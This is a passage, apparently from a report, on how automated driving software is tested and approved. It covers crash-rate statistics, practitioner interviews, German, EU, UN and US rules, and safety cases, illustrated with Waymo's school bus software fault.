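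The average also combines different kinds of road. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since, so most of its miles come from city streets. Its fleet-wide crash rate could stay excellent even if its cars drove considerably worse than people in freeway construction zones. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents, but a few dozen incidents are too few to rule out a serious risk. By the 3/n rule, 24 incidents without a collision are consistent with a collision in as many as one in eight, and even that estimate is optimistic because the incidents came in clusters.

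### Averages over many versions

Waymo's 200 million miles span many software versions, so the current version has very little weight in a cumulative crash rate. The release with the school bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at the pace of the time. At the example rate above of one serious crash per 100 million miles, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance is 0.18. If the release had made serious crashes five times as frequent, the expected number would have been 0.9, and there would still have been a 41% chance of seeing none.

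Tracking more frequent events can reveal a bad release sooner. If minor crashes or hard braking happen 100 times as often as serious crashes, the same nine weeks would contain about 18 of them instead of 0.18, and a fivefold increase would be easy to see. But a release that makes only one rule worse, as the August release did, might not change those numbers either. Waymo's engineers found that problem because they were tracking how often cars passed extended stop arms. Each rule needs its own count like this, along with the number of times the cars met the situation, and separate totals for every software version.

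## How test engineers and authorities decide that testing is enough

Counting violations for each rule and version can reveal a bad release only after it is on the road. Someone has to decide before release that testing has been enough, and test engineers have no agreed way to do this.

### What testers report

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. Song, Gao and colleagues identified 13 challenges from the interviews and sorted them into four groups.

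| Group | What practitioners find difficult | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Covering rare situations; judging whether generated scenarios are realistic | Add scenarios from road data and AI tools |
| Simulation and deployment | Reproducing light, materials and sensor effects; keeping a model's behaviour the same on the car's own computer | Improve the simulator; adapt the model and test it again |
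| Running the tests | Failures that nobody can reproduce; unstable test systems; slow access to logs; lack of time | Upload logs to the cloud; no general remedy for failures that don't repeat |
| Deciding | Defining "safe enough"; arguing that a learned system is safe; comparing companies | Structured safety arguments, but no generally effective solution |

None of the nine described an established way to tell when scenario coverage is sufficient. Instead, they combine several criteria, such as requirements fixed before the tests began, coverage figures and a target mileage for each stage of a release. Two said they rely partly on experience when it is unclear whether coverage is sufficient. Two others said that time and resources influence how much testing gets done, which is credible because it doesn't make their employers look good.

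Learned software makes the decision harder. Two interviewees said that established safety arguments don't transfer easily to complex AI systems, because it is difficult to justify the choice of scenarios, the realism of the simulator and the behaviour of a model that nobody can readily interpret.

Four years earlier, *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) reported interviews with 13 experts, ten of them from industry. One expert said, "At some point one has to say: we tested enough", and wanted a formal criterion for that point. Another wanted to convert scenarios into miles, because accident statistics use miles. The same expert knew of nobody who would guarantee that a simulator was good enough to replace tests with real vehicles. The two teams grouped their answers differently, so the fall from 31 challenges to 13 doesn't mean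 that the industry has solved 18 of them. Both lists include the question of when to stop testing.

Guannan Lou and colleagues published a larger study in 2022, based on interviews at ten companies and a survey of 100 developers. They found that developers' needs included faster tests and help with finding unexpected situations. If the 100 developers were a random sample, a percentage from the survey would be accurate to within about ten points.

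Nine interviews are a good way to find out which problems exist, but they are too few to estimate how common those problems are. If 30% of companies have a certain problem, a random sample of nine has a 96% chance of including at least one company with it. But if none of the nine has a method for judging coverage, as many as 28% of all companies could still have one, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound.

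The nine people weren't a random sample either. The researchers knew seven of them or had contact with them through earlier projects. None of the nine was based in the United States, so the results may not describe Waymo or Zoox. The researchers also relied on what people told them and did not inspect any test records.

### Waiting until nothing new turns up

Two of Song and colleagues' interviewees described a criterion called data saturation, which means driving until the data contain no more surprises. Waymo has used a similar idea for emergencies that other road users cause. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company collects such scenarios from human crashes, its own driving and expert knowledge. Waymo expects the collection to converge on a representative set. It compares its software's results in these scenarios with those of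 a modelled human driver who is sober and watching the road. The tests are one of several methods Waymo uses to judge whether a system is ready.

Testers can measure saturation with the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of situation types seen exactly once by the total number of situations recorded. The result is roughly the chance that the next situation will be of a type they have never seen. If a company has sorted a million encounters into types, and 200 of those types occurred only once, about one encounter in 5,000 will be of a new type. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and has one encounter per mile would meet about 400 of these new types of encounter every week.

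The estimate depends heavily on how finely the company sorts its encounters. If "stopped school bus" is a single type, the first bus without a queue doesn't count as new, so the data can look saturated even though the software has never encountered one. A finer list might separate buses with and without a queue, but only if someone thought the queue mattered.

### Germany's rule for cars that learn on the road

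In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) set out 20 rules. Rule 18 covers "self-learning" systems, the commission's term for those that use online learning. Such systems "may be ethically allowed if, and to the extent that, they generate safety gains", and they "must not be deployed unless they meet the safety requirements" for functions relevant to controlling the vehicle.

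The commission wanted regulators to keep self-learning systems away from safety-critical functions until people could be sufficiently certain that these systems judge situations correctly. It thought a car could reasonably learn its owner's driving style to adapt how it interacts with that person.

The commission also noted that self-learning cars would become different from one another. If 1,000 cars each learn from their own trips, they soon run 1,000 different models. Three million test scenarios completed without a failure by one car then support a claim about that car only.

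Rule 18 also recommends adding relevant scenarios to "a central scenario catalogue at a neutral body", which could develop common standards and acceptance tests. Manufacturers would report situations that their cars had misinterpreted, and an independent public institution would store them. With such a catalogue, every company could have tested its software on Cruise's crash into the articulated bus, but Waymo's testers would still have had to think of a pickup towed backwards themselves.

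Manufacturers can fit their software to the scenarios in a published catalogue, as the ITF warned. A neutral body could address this by publishing some scenarios and keeping others for its own tests. The commission's rules were recommendations, not law. In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

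### What a European approval covers

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of driverless vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the approval process for the driving system. The manufacturer submits documents on the operational design domain, the hazards it has considered, the scenarios it has tested and the results. The authority spot-checks the safety argument and tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic. The manufacturer also needs a safety management certificate, which is valid for at most three years. Simulation can add to the prescribed physical tests but can't replace them. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report safety-relevant events.

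For some situations the regulation contains a numerical criterion. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least:

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, v. For a car with belted passengers, β is the braking deceleration, 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1 seconds the car may take to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it may take to reach full braking.

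In the earlier cut-in example, the closing speed was 8 m/s, so the limit is 0.92 seconds, or a gap of 7.3 metres. Software that waits half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs a gap of 12 metres, so it would fail at gaps between 7.3 and 12 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after the same delay, it needs 9.3 metres and still fails between 7.3 and 9.3. The criterion applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A manufacturer can use different parameters if it justifies them and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

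No formula of this kind can cover every situation, so the manufacturer also has to set and defend its own acceptance criteria. It must show that its system won't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement is well suited to detecting a fleet that is safe on average but gets one rule badly wrong. It works only if someone has listed the relevant scenario and knows how often human drivers fail in it. Nobody has a good figure for school buses in the United States.

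The Commission suggests an indicative overall target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The approval scheme has mostly been limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. That many vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours, so the authority has to rely on other evidence when it approves them.

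In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the limit only for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for their tests. Starting with parking makes sense because a car at that speed can stop within a few metres and faces a much smaller range of situations than on a city street.

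The 2022 performance requirements apply to learned and hand-written software alike. A manufacturer that uses "continuous learning algorithms" has to document how they process data, but the regulation does not ban them outright.

The manufacturer must also document every input to the driving system and how each affects the car's behaviour, which could be harder for learned software. For the hand-written braking rule, this takes a few lines about the gap and the closing speed. An end-to-end network with eight cameras of two million pixels each has 16 million inputs, and the effect of any one pixel depends on the others. A manufacturer can explain what each camera is for, which may satisfy the authority, but this wouldn't distinguish the signal rule from the queue rule.

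### The UN rules and their status

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first international rules for fully driverless systems, in two parallel texts (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that also includes countries without such approvals, such as the United States. It takes effect only through national law.

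Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so.

Both texts combine several kinds of evidence. The summary of the global regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Each can make up for a weakness in another. A simulator can run millions of scenarios, and track tests help check whether its results are realistic. Road tests include situations that nobody scripted. An audit can reveal that a company ignores failures its own engineers report, which no driving test would show. Monitoring is needed to find problems that the other methods missed.

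Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China's representative said that her country's regulation would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions.

The flexible approach is reasonable, because no fixed list of tests could establish that a learned policy is safe. But it relies heavily on the assessor's judgement, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will normally have to accept an approval from any of the others. UN experts are writing guidance to make these judgements more consistent, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

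GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the two texts mention no separate test for learned functions. Going by these summaries, a manufacturer has to make the same kind of safety case for a neural network as for hand-written code. The draft global regulation did include a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and in December 2025 two industry associations submitted a paper to clarify it.

Under a May 2026 proposal for the guidance document, manufacturers would analyse every safety-relevant occurrence, but the analysis wouldn't have to lead to a correction, and they could close a case without carrying out every correction they had identified (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the papers for a June workshop). There are good reasons for this leeway, since some crashes are unavoidable and retraining after each one would risk negative flips. However, the manufacturer would decide which errors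 to leave uncorrected.

The UN rules will probably change soon. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, and in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA's advocacy director warned against treating the current version as the "definitive validation" of the technology.

### Who reviews a retrained version

In the EU and many other countries, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether the new software affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If so, it must notify the approval authority, which decides whether the approval still holds or the new version needs more tests. If not, the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning.

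Retraining a driving policy can change behaviour unrelated to the reason for the update, so the cautious approach is to assume that any retraining affects the approval.

A review also delays corrections. Waymo's school bus fix reached the last car 18 days after the company decided to release it. A four-week review by an authority would have more than doubled that time, and Waymo would have had to keep its cars away from school buses in the meantime or accept further violations.

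One possible compromise is for makers and regulators to agree in advance on how software will be updated and tested. In the United States, makers of medical devices can ask the regulator to approve a plan that states which kinds of retraining they intend and which tests each new version must pass. They can then release versions that fit the plan without applying again. For driving software, such a plan would need fresh scenarios for each version and limits on both total failures and failures in scenarios that the previous version passed.

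Online learning hardly fits any of this, because the model changes without a release that anyone can review. The EU regulation also requires the car to record which software version was running at each safety-relevant event. If the model had changed since the last release, the version number would no longer identify which model was driving the car.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

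In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests how well an automated system drives. No federal agency has to approve the software before its first release or after retraining. NHTSA can investigate and demand data after release, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Some states also require their own permits, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

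| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first cars enter service | An authority examines the documents, checks the company's safety management and tests the car | The company certifies the car itself; some states require a permit |
| Before a retrained version goes out | The company assesses the change and must notify the authority if it affects the approval | The company decides, within the terms of any state permit |
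| After a fault appears | The company reports and corrects it; authorities can order a recall or withdraw the approval | The company recalls the cars, or NHTSA orders it to |

A company in the United States can therefore release new software as soon as it is satisfied with it, so both fixes and new errors can reach the road quickly. Waymo released both its August 2025 software and the November correction this way.

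NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. Even a strict chapter on safety cases would not be binding unless Congress or the agency turned it into a rule.

### What goes into a safety case

The best-known standard for such safety cases is UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020. A company that follows it states its safety claims and supports each one with an argument and evidence. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of miles or a pass mark. It lists many hazards and other topics, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't need to. It also requires an independent assessment. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, deals specifically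 with AI in road vehicles. It covers topics such as how to choose training data and how to argue that a learned component meets its safety requirements.

Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 100,000 stopped school buses. It needs at least four supporting claims:

- The perception software reports the bus's signals correctly.
- The driving policy stops and waits when it receives that report.
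- Remote assistants don't overrule a correct stop.
- The latest retraining has not weakened any of this.

Scenario tests of the driving software provide evidence mainly for the first two claims. The third claim, which concerns people, failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. The fourth needs a comparison between versions. If an assessor is 95% confident in each claim, confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% doubts can add up to 20%.

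### One company's release criteria

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo reviews the evidence before deployment, then monitors whether its cars perform as well as it assumed when approving them. In guidelines published in 2025, Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo explained that reviewers assess the remaining risk of a new software version against criteria that include predicted collisions, collision-avoidance tests and compliance with traffic rules. A version that crashes less often but breaks more traffic laws would therefore raise a concern that reviewers could miss if they looked only at the average crash rate.

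Waymo reviews every release, so the August 2025 version must have passed review with the school bus fault in it. A likely reason is that the fault arose only when new predictions were combined with an older feature. Reviewers can consider such a combination only if a test has produced it or someone has suspected it.

### Whether the argument can be better than its evidence

Critics of safety cases can point to that release. If every bus scenario in the test set includes a queue of cars, the claim that the policy responds to the bus's signals has very little support, and a carefully structured argument doesn't add any. The argument may do harm by making weak evidence look thorough.

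In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as documentation.

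Defenders reply that a safety case makes missing evidence easier to notice. An assessor who sees only a pass rate of 99.9% in 10,000 scenarios can't tell that the simulator always supplied the right answer from the remote assistant. If the safety case includes a separate claim about assistants, the assessor can ask what evidence supports it. The company can also support its claims with more than scenario tests, for example with a calculation for a hand-written limit, or by keeping its cars away from roads where the evidence is weak.

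UL 4600 also calls for indicators that show during service whether a claim still holds. If the cars meet 2,000 stopped buses a week and the claimed rate of one violation in 100,000 encounters is correct, they should commit about one violation a year. The chance of two or more within four weeks would be about 0.3%, so a second violation in that time would be a strong reason to reopen the case.

The reply is convincing for gaps that an assessor can think of, but much weaker for a cue that nobody suspects, because neither the claims nor the scenarios will cover it. An outside assessor might suspect something the developers overlooked, especially if the assessor can choose new tests and refuse the release. A European approval authority can do both. In the United States, no federal rule requires a company to show its safety case to anyone before deploying its cars.
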